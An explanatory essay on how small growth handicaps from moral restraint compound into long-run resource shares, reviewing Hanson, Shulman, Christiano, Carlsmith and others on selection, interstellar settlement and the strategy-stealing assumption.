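# Small growth handicaps and long-run shares: does moral restraint cost an agent nearly everything or a modest fraction?

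## The question and the arithmetic of relative growth

Moral restraint can slow an agent's growth. Suppose two agents begin with equal resources, reinvest most of what they earn, and differ only in that the first refuses some profitable acts because it thinks them wrong, while the second refuses nothing. The agents might be firms, states or, in much of the writing on the subject, civilisations spreading between the stars. If the refusals slightly reduce the first agent's growth each year, it falls behind and the gap compounds. Economists, philosophers and futurists disagree about how much the first agent eventually loses. Some expect it to end up with a negligible share of all resources. Others expect it to lose only a modest fraction, because they expect growth to end, space to run out or owners to become secure long before its share becomes that small.

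The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the standard examples of such restraint in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* A good agent may decline to lie, cheat or steal, and may reject strategies that work through exploitation, tyranny or suffering. He also listed activities that take time or resources, such as pausing to reflect, protecting frail biological humans, or keeping one's successors from drifting to other values. He describes all of these as a tax that comes from the content of the values, separate from the technical difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue a chosen goal. A particular constraint may not slow growth (honesty, for example, has obvious commercial uses), but the arithmetic assumes only that some constraint does.

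The debate goes back to a model of interstellar settlement in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, where the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that if colonists differ enough and the wave of colonisation runs long enough, selection leaves the leading edge to those who travel at the highest sustainable speed. Carl Shulman answered in 2012 that a civilisation devoted to welfare could expand almost as fast as one devoted to expansion, and turn to welfare afterwards. In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argued more generally that selection favours patient agents but need not favour any particular values among them. In 2019 he gave the name "strategy-stealing assumption" to the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy their rivals use to gain influence, and so keep their share. Carlsmith's talk reopened the pessimistic case by suggesting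 that this copying might fail because of moral constraints or because of "locust-like" values, which favour growth and resource consumption for their own sake.

### Odds under a constant handicap

An agent's share is the fraction of all resources that it controls, or that all agents with the same values together control. Its odds are its resources divided by its rivals' resources. A share of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and a share of 20% to odds of 0.25. Odds are easier to compound than shares, and the share equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

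The handicap is how much a moral constraint slows an agent's growth relative to rivals without it. An absolute handicap, c, is measured in percentage points of growth per year. If the rival grows at 2% a year and the constrained agent at 1.9%, c is 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001.

Let the rival grow at a rate g, compounding continuously. After T years it has multiplied its resources by exp(gT), and the constrained agent has multiplied its own by exp((g − c)T). Divide the second by the first and g cancels:

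odds after T years = starting odds × exp(−cT)

From an equal start, the constrained agent's share is then as follows.

| Absolute handicap | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points a year | 49.8% | 47.5% | 26.9% |
| 0.1 points a year | 47.5% | 26.9% | 0.005% |
| 1 point a year | 26.9% | 0.005% | effectively zero |

These figures apply compound interest to illustrative handicaps, which are not yet estimates for any actual agent. The same figures recur along the diagonals because only the product of c and T matters. With a handicap of 0.1 points, the odds halve about every 693 years. Over a century, the loss would be hard to distinguish from the effects of wars, inventions and luck, but after 10,000 years an agent that began with half of everything would have about one part in 22,000. Compounding once a year instead of continuously changes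 little. At growth rates of 2% and 1.9%, the share after 10,000 years is 0.0055% instead of 0.0045%.

If the handicap is permanent, a head start delays an agent's decline but does not prevent it. An agent that begins with 99% of all resources and has the same 0.1-point handicap takes about 4,600 years to fall to one half, and another 4,600 to fall to 1%. In general, multiplying the starting odds by some factor delays the decline by the logarithm of that factor divided by c.

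Because g cancels, the formula depends only on the gap between the two growth rates, and it still applies when neither agent is growing. If a rival stays the same size while the constrained agent shrinks by 0.1% a year, the rival gains on it at the same pace as if both were growing at rates 0.1 percentage points apart. So c does not become zero just because growth ends.

Some moral costs are level costs, which leave an agent permanently smaller by a fixed fraction but growing as fast as its rivals. An agent that gives up a tenth of its resources at the start has odds of 0.9 and a share of 47.4%, whether after a hundred years or a million. A growth handicap of 0.1 points a year does less damage at first, but it matches that 10% level cost after 105 years and keeps adding to the loss. Repeated level costs also act like a growth handicap. An agent that loses another 10% every century has, in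 effect, a handicap of about 0.1 points a year.

Even a one-off loss is harmless in the long run only if growth rates do not depend on size, as in ordinary exponential growth. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates this with national economies. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same rate, the ratio stays at eight. The essay also describes superexponential growth, in which the growth rate rises with output. Larger economies then grow faster, so an initial lead widens until the leader produces more than 99% of world output.

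Under the essay's growth equation, a one-time level cost becomes a growing handicap. If the constrained agent starts 10% smaller than its rival and both follow the same accelerating curve, its share falls to 32% by the time the rival has grown tenfold, and to under 8% by the time the rival has grown a hundredfold. This result assumes that the two agents neither trade nor learn from each other. The essay acknowledges that much depends on this assumption, and it treats as fairly convincing the objection that laggards can copy technologies the leader worked hard to develop. So the calculation shows how a level cost could turn into a growth handicap, but doesn't establish that it would.

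### Share, wealth and value

An agent can grow enormously richer even as its share of total resources falls. At 1.9% a year, the constrained agent multiplies its resources by nearly 180 million over a thousand years, while its share drops from 50% to 27%.

Whether the comparison matters depends on what the agent wants resources for. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* quotes Christiano applying the point to humans who acquire AI competitors. He observes that a rising China makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless the two countries come into conflict. He worries because people also care about their fraction of influence over the future, which can shrink while everyone gets richer. Hanson makes the corresponding point about evolution in a 2021 post, *On Evolved Values*. He says people may be content to pursue their present values with their present resources,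 but they must then accept that tendencies like theirs will be a declining fraction of future behaviour.

A single choice can move the two quantities in opposite directions. In Forethought's example, a United States trying to outgrow the rest of the world might block profitable sales of new technology abroad, which would lower American output but raise its share of future world output. An agent that cares only about its own consumption should make the sale, while one that wants to determine what happens to the galaxy has a reason not to.

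This divergence ends at saturation, when all obtainable resources have owners. The total is then fixed, so an agent that loses share also loses resources.

Both quantities differ from the fraction of attainable value that gets realised. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* takes up an earlier claim that, without serious and coordinated efforts to promote the best outcomes, only a narrow range of likely futures capture most of the achievable value. If that is right, an agent could control half of all resources and still realise far less than half of the achievable value because it aimed at the wrong thing. It could also do better than its share suggests if its rivals happen to produce some of what it values.

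The value lost when an agent's share shrinks therefore depends on what the winners do. Christiano suspected in 2013 that explicit altruists would be responsible for most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. But if the other 99% produces almost nothing of value, total value is nearly proportional to the altruists' share, and a drop from 50% to 1% destroys about 98% of it. The loss is smaller if the winners' world contains goods of its own. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously even for locusts, since they would have to be highly intelligent and consciousness might come with any sufficiently sophisticated mind, but he leaves the question open. Calculations of compound growth can't settle either view, because both are judgements about value.

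A modest expected loss can also be mistaken for a forecast that the actual loss will be modest. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put about 80% on defence dominance, a condition in which holding resources is much easier than taking them, and concluded that leaving locusts unchecked loses perhaps 20% of value in expectation. This figure is one person's guess, and it averages over very different worlds. Someone who accepts it may still think it quite possible that nearly all the value will be lost.

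### Expansion instead of elapsed time

So far the handicap has been a fixed number of percentage points per year. Many constraints are more naturally described by a proportional handicap, h, which is the fraction of its rival's growth rate that the agent loses. If the rival grows at 2% a year, losing 0.1 points is a proportional handicap of 5%. If the rival speeds up to 100% a year, a 5% handicap slows the agent by five points a year, while a fixed 0.1-point handicap still slows it by only 0.1.

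Suppose the rival multiplies its resources by a total factor M, over any period and at any pace. The constrained agent, growing at (1 − h) times the rival's rate throughout, multiplies its own by M^(1 − h). Dividing gives the proportional form:

final odds = starting odds × M^(−h)

Elapsed time affects the odds only through the number of doublings. With h at 1%, an agent doubles 247.5 times while its rival doubles 250 times. The agent is then 2.5 doublings behind, which puts the odds at about 0.18, whether the rival's doublings took a year each or a week each.

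Karnofsky's 2021 essay *This Can't Go On* gives figures that help estimate how large M could be. Growth of 2% a year for 8,200 years would make the world economy about 3×10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. An economy that doubled every year would reach limits of this kind in at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach them in about 20 years. Karnofsky also cites a calculation in which energy consumption growing at 2.3% a year would match the output of all the stars in the galaxy combined within 2,500 years. At that rate each tenfold increase takes about a century, so M is roughly 10^25.

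Putting these magnitudes into the formula, with an equal start, gives the final shares below.

| Path of the rival's expansion | Total expansion M | h = 0.1% | h = 1% | h = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use, 2.3% a year for 2,500 years | 10^25 | 48.6% | 36.0% | 5.3% |
| Output, 2% a year for 8,200 years | 3×10^70 | 46.0% | 16.5% | 0.03% |
| Output, doubling monthly for 20 years | 1.8×10^72 | 45.9% | 15.9% | 0.02% |
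| Output, doubling yearly for 250 years | 1.8×10^75 | 45.7% | 15.0% | 0.02% |

The last three rows hardly differ, though one path takes 20 years and another takes 8,200. Only the size of h and the choice between energy and output as the thing that grows make much difference. M enters through its logarithm, so even a large error in it has a limited effect. With h at 1%, making M a billion times larger multiplies the odds by 0.81.

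The two kinds of handicap differ most when growth is fast. Suppose a constraint lowers an agent's annual growth from 2% to 1.9% today, and the rival's economy then starts doubling every month for 20 years. If the reduction stays at 0.1 points a year, the constrained agent ends with a 49.5% share. If it stays at 5% of the rival's growth rate, the agent ends with 0.02%. We can't tell from the constraint's effect today which will happen. A fixed yearly expense would behave in the first way. A rule that closes off some fraction of profitable projects, so that every doubling takes a little longer, would behave in the second, and the refusals in Carlsmith's list look more like that.

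A finite M also makes the starting position matter again. A constrained agent that starts with 99% of resources and has a proportional handicap of 1% still has 95% after an expansion by a factor of 3×10^70. The rival would have to multiply its resources by about 10^400 to reduce that share to 1%.

Whether M has a ceiling is disputed. Some of Karnofsky's readers objected that creativity might keep improving the quality of life without using ever more material, and Karnofsky replied in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. The objection matters less for shares, because if two agents are dividing up stars and atoms, the supply of these limits M, however much enjoyment each agent gets out of them.

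### When the total stays finite

Real handicaps need not be constant. A constraint might bite hard during a scramble for unclaimed resources and hardly at all afterwards. So let the absolute handicap vary over time as c(t), the gap between the two growth rates at time t. The formula for the odds keeps its shape, with a running total in place of the product cT:

odds after T years = starting odds × exp(−∫c(t)dt), with the integral running from 0 to T

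The cumulative handicap, C, is this total over all time. If C is finite, the odds settle at the starting odds times exp(−C), so an agent that starts with anything keeps a positive share. If C is infinite, the odds and the share both tend to zero. When restraint speeds growth, c(t) is negative, which reduces the total. For a constant proportional handicap, C equals h times the natural logarithm of M. A one-time loss of a fraction f of an agent's resources adds −ln(1 − f) to C, provided that growth rates do not depend on size.

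A handicap that fades towards zero can still eliminate an agent's share in the long run if it fades too slowly. If the handicap starts at 0.1 points a year and halves every century, its total over all time is about 0.14, and an agent that began with half keeps 46% permanently. If it instead fades as 0.1/(1 + t/100) points after t years, the total grows without limit, because the integral of 1/(1 + t/100) is a logarithm. The agent's share then falls towards zero, but slowly, with about 39% left after 10,000 years, 28% after a million and 17% after a billion.

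That example also shows that an infinite limit may tell us little about any period we care about. Knowing that the cumulative handicap is finite can be just as uninformative, because the loss may still be large. From an equal start, a cumulative handicap of 0.1 leaves a share of 47.5%, a handicap of 1 leaves 27%, and a handicap of 5 leaves 0.7%. Only the first would strike most people as a modest loss. An optimist therefore has to show that the total converges to something small.

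The main disagreements can all be stated as disagreements about C. Anyone who expects the share to vanish must assume that the handicap never dies out, or dies out too slowly for its total to be finite. If the rival's total expansion has a ceiling, a constant proportional handicap has a finite total, and the disagreement is then about the size of h. If a constraint lowers an agent's level of resources but not its long-run growth rate, the total is finite even when growth never stops. The strategy-stealing assumption is stronger than either of these because it sets c(t) to zero from the start, at least for agents that can copy everything their rivals do.

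For the settlement of new territory, the questions are how much handicap accumulates before the frontier closes and whether a slower settler loses ground in proportion to its delay or is cut off altogether. Once the frontier has closed, secure property brings c(t) to zero only if owners save at the same rate and turnover, the rate at which claimed resources are lost and become open to competition again, is negligible. An agent that runs down its stock by an extra 0.1% every year for the sake of its values has a handicap of 0.1 percentage points, and it will lose its share even without theft, war or an open frontier.

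## The case that a small handicap ends in a negligible share

A constrained agent's share tends to zero only if its handicap keeps adding up, and people who expect this often have space settlement in mind. In Hanson's model, resources lie in "oases" such as stars, with almost nothing between them. A colony sends out "seeds", craft that carry what a new colony needs to start. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, partly because the leading seeds travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, so it goes to whoever lands first. Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving, and that colonists differ in what they want and are independent enough to act on it.

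### Selection at the frontier

Each colony faces a trade-off. If it stays longer at its oasis it accumulates more resources and can launch more seeds, but it launches them later. If its seeds fly farther they need fewer stops, but more of them die on the way. Hanson writes x for the distance between one colony and the next, T for the time from one landing to the next, and G for the number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to new oases:

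G = resources at launch ÷ (cost of one seed × seeds launched per survivor)

Suppose that colonies at the edge of settlement have a G above 1, so their numbers grow while they keep pace with the edge. Some of them could then pull ahead by leaving a little earlier or flying a little farther and accepting fewer offspring. Their descendants would become the new edge. This can continue until the colonists have no surplus offspring left to give up. The colonists at a stable edge are therefore those with the highest average speed, x/T, that keeps G at 1. On average, one of the seeds each colony there launches founds a new colony, however many it launches.

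Colonists competing at the frontier have nothing to spare for other purposes. A scrupulous lineage might take 1,010 years per hop, compared with a fast lineage's 1,000, because it declines to exploit each oasis in some profitable way. After a hundred hops it would be a full hop behind, and the oases it was heading for would already be taken. A 1% difference in speed, which hardly matters over a single hop, would have shut it out of the frontier.

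The speed comes from using up the oases. Colonists convert whatever supports rapid growth into capital and then into seeds, and they leave once local growth begins to slow. They would also devote far more resources to each seed if that made it more likely to survive the trip. If the risk of destruction is constant per unit of distance, and a colony must send a trillion plain seeds for one to arrive, then a million seeds twice as tough would do equally well, as would a thousand seeds four times as tough.

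Hanson compares what remains to a forest after a wildfire, with the kindling gone and the slow-burning trunks mostly intact. Colonists who fall behind still have the values of ancestors who raced, so they try to catch up with the frontier instead of building anything lasting. Starlight and the mass of stars may go largely unused, because the engineering needed to collect them might take too long to yield a return.

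These unused resources leave a gap in the pessimistic argument, because a patient lineage could follow the racers and live on what they ignored. Its share of all resources might then be large even if it held none of the frontier. Hanson acknowledges having hardly modelled slower waves of colonists with different preferences. He does calculate that a second wave from the same origin, moving at 79% of the first wave's speed, would reach about half the first wave's volume (0.79 cubed is 0.49). Hanson gives good reason to think that fast colonists will hold the frontier, but he doesn't establish that they will own nearly everything behind it.

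*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) retells the model in plain language and explains when coordination could still prevent the race. While the region around Earth is growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced expeditions to overrun anyone who breaks away. Once that growth slows, colonists on a fast frontier are increasingly hard to catch or threaten, since even long-range weapons are easier to dodge from farther away. Any agreement to restrain the colonists therefore has to take effect before growth near Earth slows.

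Hanson also assumes that even moderately developed oases can fend off invaders with few resources. So a slower lineage may keep everything it has settled, but its share still shrinks as the total settled volume grows. If it loses access to fresh oases when the frontier has covered a tenth of its eventual distance, it can hold at most a thousandth of the volume finally settled.

Hanson claimed only at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants. One assumption is that no seed can cross a million light-years quickly and reliably in a single voyage, so colonists must stop often. *Space races*, a paper hosted by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains that these short hops give selection many generations in which to act, whereas long-range settlement involves few generations and might lead to different strategies.

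### Selection for reproduction as a goal

Colonists might race for many different motives, but in *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues that selection will eventually simplify the motives as well. Evolution has given humans a jumble of habits and desires that worked well enough for producing descendants in past environments. He thinks a mind does better in varied and changing environments if it knows in the abstract that it wants more descendants and can work out how to get them. With enough further evolution, he expects such minds to prevail, whether biological or artificial.

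Social institutions would change which traits help agents reproduce, but they would not remove selection pressure. If crowds punish people who break their norms, selection favours those who please the crowd. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection favours those who gain influence over it. Selection would also act on groups that reproduce as units.

Hanson's example of someone who builds a useful bridge shows how the argument applies to morality. If building it reduces the long-run reproduction of whatever made that person public-spirited, civilisation gains a bridge but will later have fewer people inclined to build them. The same problem applies to spreading a single admired habit. Someone may succeed in making purple fashionable, but if the traits that led them to promote it are dying out, purple will probably decline too.

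Hanson thinks the only way to avoid this outcome is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. This would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, and he thinks the resulting stagnation would risk a slow decay. He concedes that many equilibria may be possible, including some in which maximising reproduction also serves other values, though the conditions for such an equilibrium might be hard to maintain.

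He later changed his forecast of what evolved agents would say about their values, but largely kept his forecast of how they would behave. *More On Evolved Values* compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression. An evolved agent might sincerely profess other values while a less public part of its mind pursued long-run evolutionary impact.

Jim Buhler generalised Hanson's argument in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, part of his Effective Altruism Forum sequence *What values will control the Future?* (2023). Some values lead to more expansion than others, so, all else equal, we should expect whoever controls the most resources to hold values that favour expansion. An agent that wants to spread for the sake of spreading will probably settle more space than one that objects to polluting it. Buhler also quotes an earlier, bleaker version of the worry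 from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) explores scenarios in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every form of being that we care about.

Buhler considers his thesis trivially true but is unsure how strong the effect is. He expects more selection within a civilisation than between civilisations, unless the civilisation locks in its values early. One commenter replied that strong selection needs many diverse agents competing for a long time, with the winners gaining more influence or more offspring. The commenter saw only weak pressure so far in the contest to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), where the leading people seemed greedier than average, but not drastically.

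Buhler answered that a race for space has not begun, so we shouldn't expect to see its effects yet. He imagined "safe grabbers", who want expansion only if it is safe, and "pure grabbers", who simply want it. If the safe grabbers form their own group, he expects them to lose the race. If they join the pure grabbers to restrain them, they slow the project down, and only those who stop pressing for safety keep their places. Careful values then disappear from the group even though no rival group has outgrown it.

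Another commenter raised a possibility worse than slow growth. Every route to the most advanced technology might require something that an agent's values forbid, such as running computations that suffer. The agent would then never reach that level, and rivals who did could subjugate it or wipe it out. If another route avoids the forbidden step, the agent can take it and may only be delayed.

### Why competition might continue

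This kind of selection ends if someone can stop the competition. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, examines how likely that is. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which rivalry pushes the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". Such a future need not be bad. He does not count competition that people deliberately set up within a future they have chosen, such as markets and elections. He also excludes compromises that leave everyone partly dissatisfied, if the dominant actors could have agreed to them in advance.

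Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food from a given area than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies could support larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced, and he doubts that most people would have chosen the change if they had been given a choice.

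Competition could shape the long-run future in a similar way by making some set of practices permanently advantageous. It could also change what the actors want, and then stopping it would be too late, because whoever chose the future would already have different values. Assadi imagines digital minds that people copy and modify to make them better workers, until the minds lose whatever doesn't help them compete. In an extreme version that he takes from Bostrom, they lose conscious experience.

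Assadi identifies conditions that might prevent such an outcome. One is a world government, which could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. But no state has ever ruled the world, and even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time left to life on Earth.

Strong coordination among many actors could do the same without a central ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited their licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved one spot along each day, and monitored and enforced the system themselves. Rivals with more at stake would need firmer guarantees. They might put large sums in escrow. They might also jointly build machines to enforce their treaties, but then each side would have to trust the other's engineering. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote innocent-looking software for a simulated nuclear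 inspection. The winning program could be made to accept an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, which would let a state get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a group ignore its competitors without losing its influence over the future. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands had something like this advantage until farming peoples got ships that could reach them.

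If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all these conditions fail, it is at least as likely as their all failing. Assadi estimates this by multiplying the chance of no world government, the chance of no strong coordination given no world government, and the chance of no defensive advantage given neither of the others. With 50% at each step, he gets 12.5%. He concludes that dismissing the possibility requires great confidence that at least one condition will hold. However, being 80% sure of each condition, even supposing that the earlier ones have failed, is enough to lower the figure to 0.8%. But the failures might have common causes. For example, if deception is easier than verification, it could undermine both treaties and the voluntary formation of a world government.

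This figure is also not the probability that moral agents end up with a negligible share, because an evolutionary future could contain plenty of what they value. Assadi leaves open how good or bad such a future would be.

### Costly practices today

Many practices that look like competitive handicaps survive today, which seems to count against strong selection. Assadi gives the example of many countries restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He also mentions constitutions and features of world religions that have lasted without obviously being the most competitive options.

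He replies that present conditions are unusual because technology changes so fast that selection has little time to spread the practices best suited to any one stage. With an absolute handicap of 0.1 points a year, an agent that starts with half of all resources still has 49.3% after 30 years. If new technology then makes its restraint harmless, or even useful, the decline stops. If technology stagnates, the handicap can keep compounding until the agent has almost nothing.

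These practices may also persist because most people today live well above subsistence and can afford some inefficiency. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop rising. Population growth could then push it back towards subsistence, leaving people with less to spend on their values.

This reply undermines the hope that an end to growth will protect moral agents. A long period of unchanging technology could follow, in which agents compete for a fixed total and selection could be more severe than it is now. But the reply also implies that practices that handicap their followers will survive as long as technology keeps changing quickly, which makes recent history nearly useless as a test. Periods of slower technological change should be more informative. Some features of world religions lasted through centuries of such change, so either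 they handicapped believers less than they seem to have, or selection was weaker than Assadi's argument suggests.

### Rivals who do not want to stop

Even perfectly enforceable treaties would not end every destructive contest, because sometimes one side does not want to stop. Carlsmith distinguishes these conflicts from races that all the participants would like to stop. In an ordinary arms race, for example, both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Better technology might help them by making commitments more credible, and Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many such races.

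Carlsmith's example of the other kind begins with a utilitarian and a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips. Both want to use galaxies for something, so both gain from an agreement not to waste them. A locust-like agent arrives in a galaxy and burns it to reach the next one, say, 1% faster. The utilitarian cannot offer the locust a mutually beneficial agreement to end the waste, because the locust wants to consume resources as fast as possible. He also supposes that locusts enjoy building weapons, so an arms race with them would be equally hard to end by negotiation.

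Carlsmith cites the burning of the cosmic commons as a race that everyone would prefer to slow down. That is true at the start of Hanson's race, when colonists with many different aims burn resources only to avoid losing. But after enough generations of selection, the colonists at the edge mainly value staying there, and they would reject an agreement to slow down that their ancestors would have welcomed. The chance to bargain may therefore disappear even if nobody starts out with locust-like values. Carlsmith sees a similar pressure more generally, since an agent may gain a competitive advantage by coming to value power or growth for its own sake.

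Moral agents could also lose to more ordinary rivals. Carlsmith counts refusals and precautions as a tax on good values, and suggests that some values may also be easier to persuade people of than others. He warns against taking comfort from the recent success of liberal societies, because about a hundred years of evidence covers few of the possible political strategies. Less reflective agents might even win by making moral mistakes that they would recognise as mistakes if they reflected.

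Deontological constraints forbid acts such as lying or stealing even when those acts would produce better results. They are a particularly direct problem for the strategy-stealing assumption, because an agent bound by them may understand how its rival is winning and still refuse to copy it. Carlsmith thinks this worry has some force whatever the rival's values are.

He is less sure of the argument from locusts, which he called "a little cheat-sy" in the Q&A after the talk. He can search every imaginable value system for a rival that puts good values at a disadvantage, but the rivals that actually arise may have scruples or vulnerabilities of their own. He also does not think that competitiveness forms a single ranking. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land, and strategies can beat one another in a circle, in which case no type has to win permanently.

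Much also depends on the physics of settlement and warfare in space, in which Carlsmith claims no expertise. He concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption "may well be false in important ways" and that the best futures would probably require considerable control over competition, at least from locust-like agents. He also finds such control frightening, because an authority strong enough to keep certain values from arising or spreading could become oppressive or leave the world stagnant.

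### What the argument needs

Any of these processes can leave moral agents with almost nothing only if the difference between them and their rivals is heritable, the handicap does not fade, and competition continues.

Hanson's 1998 model assumes that colonists' values vary and that descendants largely keep their ancestors' preferences. His later essay argues that selection will reach those values in almost any environment. Assadi describes how AGI might preserve goals indefinitely, because it could correct errors that would corrupt them, would not die naturally and could be reset if it drifted. He presents this as a way for humanity to choose its future. But if rival groups each preserved different goals this way, their differences would become perfectly heritable. No agent would drift towards locust-like values, but those that already had them could still outgrow the rest.

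Assadi and Hanson give a fuller defence of the premise that competition continues. Assadi explains what would have to exist to end it, and Hanson explains why a frontier might escape control, though neither claims that competition is certain to continue.

The persistence of the handicap is mostly an assumption. In Hanson's model, technology is fixed and the race goes on, so a slower method stays slower. Even a tiny difference in speed then decides who holds the edge. But he doesn't estimate how much moral restraint would slow an agent, or show that it would slow one at all. Carlsmith lists possible disadvantages without measuring them, and Buhler says that value systems may differ little in how readily they expand.

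Shulman replies that the handicap need not last, because a civilisation that wants happy lives can settle space first and create them afterwards. Postponement works less well for a deontological constraint, because an agent that objects to exploitation can't exploit others throughout the race and then satisfy its principles by stopping at the end.

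## The case that growth ends before the loss is large

Shulman (2012) imagines two neighbouring advanced civilisations that start settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians like to turn star systems into large numbers of people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and create little welfare or even cause suffering. An even split without waste would be half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly, whereas if the Locusts were bound to take nearly everything, nobody could do much to prevent the waste. Shulman thinks the Locusts would have almost no advantage if the Eudaimonians delayed producing welfare until the race was over.

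### Racing first and enjoying later

Both civilisations would send self-replicating probes, machines that land at a star, build copies of themselves and launch the copies onward. Each probe needs an AI system to guide it, along with astronomical and technical records that might fill many exabytes (billions of gigabytes). Shulman estimates that instructions to produce welfare at the end would add perhaps a billionth to the data the probe carries. The probe could carry either a full description of the goal or a command to obey later orders that travel behind the frontier.

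Shulman suggests that the Eudaimonians' extra instructions might slow their travel by only a trillionth, because engines, fuel, shielding and construction machinery could outweigh the data by orders of magnitude. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, which light crosses in less than four days. A meteorite impact or an unusually wide gap between stars would matter more.

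Shulman accepts that a speed handicap of even one part in a trillion would be too much if the race never ended. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light-years apart. The Eudaimonians would fall 10 light-years behind only after travelling 10 trillion light-years, but over a trillion trillion light-years the Locusts would enclose them and take virtually everything else. In the actual universe, cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach, and the reachable ones lie within a few billion light-years. The race therefore ends at about a thousandth of the distance needed for the handicap to decide it.

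Hanson's colonists burn resources for speed, and Shulman expects the Eudaimonians to do the same at first. Machines left behind the frontier might dismantle a solar system to build rockets with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of catching up, or take apart clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that help the leaders fly a trillionth faster. Someone who wants happy people has reason to do this only while much territory remains to be won. As the reachable universe fills up, extra speed wins less territory, so the Eudaimonians could cut back well before the end and would have no reason to burn the last oases. Shulman doesn't estimate how much the race would have consumed by then.

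Hanson largely agreed in the comments. He wrote that agents who control a large part of the initial frontier can end up with a large part of the unburned resources if they first compete as aggressively as everyone else and leave each oasis unused until it has fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

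Another commenter doubted that the probes would keep their original goals throughout such a long race, because a mutation might produce probes that no longer valued happiness. Shulman had already argued that digital systems can compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes, which makes such changes far rarer than mutations in living things. His figure of a trillionth also weakens the objection, since a probe that dropped the welfare instructions would gain hardly any speed. The greater danger comes at the end of the race, when the probes that kept their goals stop to produce welfare and any mutants keep expanding. Error correction also doesn't stop an agent from changing its goals on purpose.

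The same commenter pointed out that if defending an oasis takes a lot of resources, its owners may have to keep putting them into arms and never enjoy the oasis. Shulman replied that interstellar distances are very large, but conceded that the need for defence might prevent owners from using a star's energy slowly over trillions of years, when lower temperatures would allow more computation. They could instead run their computations quickly, which would get less computation from each star but wouldn't require holding it for nearly as long.

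The commenter also asked who would build such altruistic probes. Shulman thought that launching the first ones would require mobilising huge resources, and that few people would support a plan to create Locusts. Probes that eventually produced something people valued would be easier to fund. If he is right, the Eudaimonians might start with much more than half of the frontier, although this depends on who has the power to launch probes.

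### Selection for patience

The Eudaimonians succeed by waiting, and Christiano argued in 2013 that natural selection favors this kind of patience more generally. Whatever people want from the future, they have reason to survive, acquire resources and defend them. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. The first will acquire resources too, or work with others to stop the second, rather than spend everything on happiness today while he expands unchecked.

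Christiano admits that history doesn't look much like this, and he offers two explanations. One is that animals rarely plan backwards from distant goals, so they evolved short-sighted drives to acquire and multiply. Similarly, organisations that prize growth for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that want to grow for the sake of something else struggle to do so without compromising their values.

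His other explanation is that values change as they are passed on. Parents can't pass theirs on intact, and a foundation must hire new staff to last, so its values gradually shift towards those of the people available to hire. He expects both obstacles to shrink if people build machines or organisations that can plan for distant goals and choose their successors' values.

Selection would then favour patience. Patient investors earn higher returns, people who care about the future may have more children, and political actors who care about the next century will spend their influence on shaping it. An agent's patience could offset its moral handicap. If an agent grows 0.1 percentage points faster because it saves more, and 0.1 points slower because it refuses some profitable acts, it keeps pace with an impatient rival that refuses nothing, but falls behind an equally patient one. As selection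 removes impatient rivals, scrupulous agents are left competing with unscrupulous ones who plan just as far ahead.

Neil Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, makes this problem precise. He divides people who care strongly about the long-term future into those who roughly share Christiano's values and "fanatics", such as religious or political extremists, whose values are very different. Everyone else cares mainly about the short term. He models the competition between these groups with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

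dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which its values spread, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group gains share when its values spread faster than average. The ratio of any two groups' shares compounds at the difference between their rates, so an absolute handicap has the same effect as in compound growth.

In one of Crawford's examples, people with values like Christiano's begin as 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else spreads at a rate of 1. After ten time steps they make up 60%. He then adds fanatics, who begin at 0.2% but spread at 1.8. Christiano's group now peaks at just over 20% and then declines. Continuing the same equation to the twentieth step puts the group at about 1.2%.

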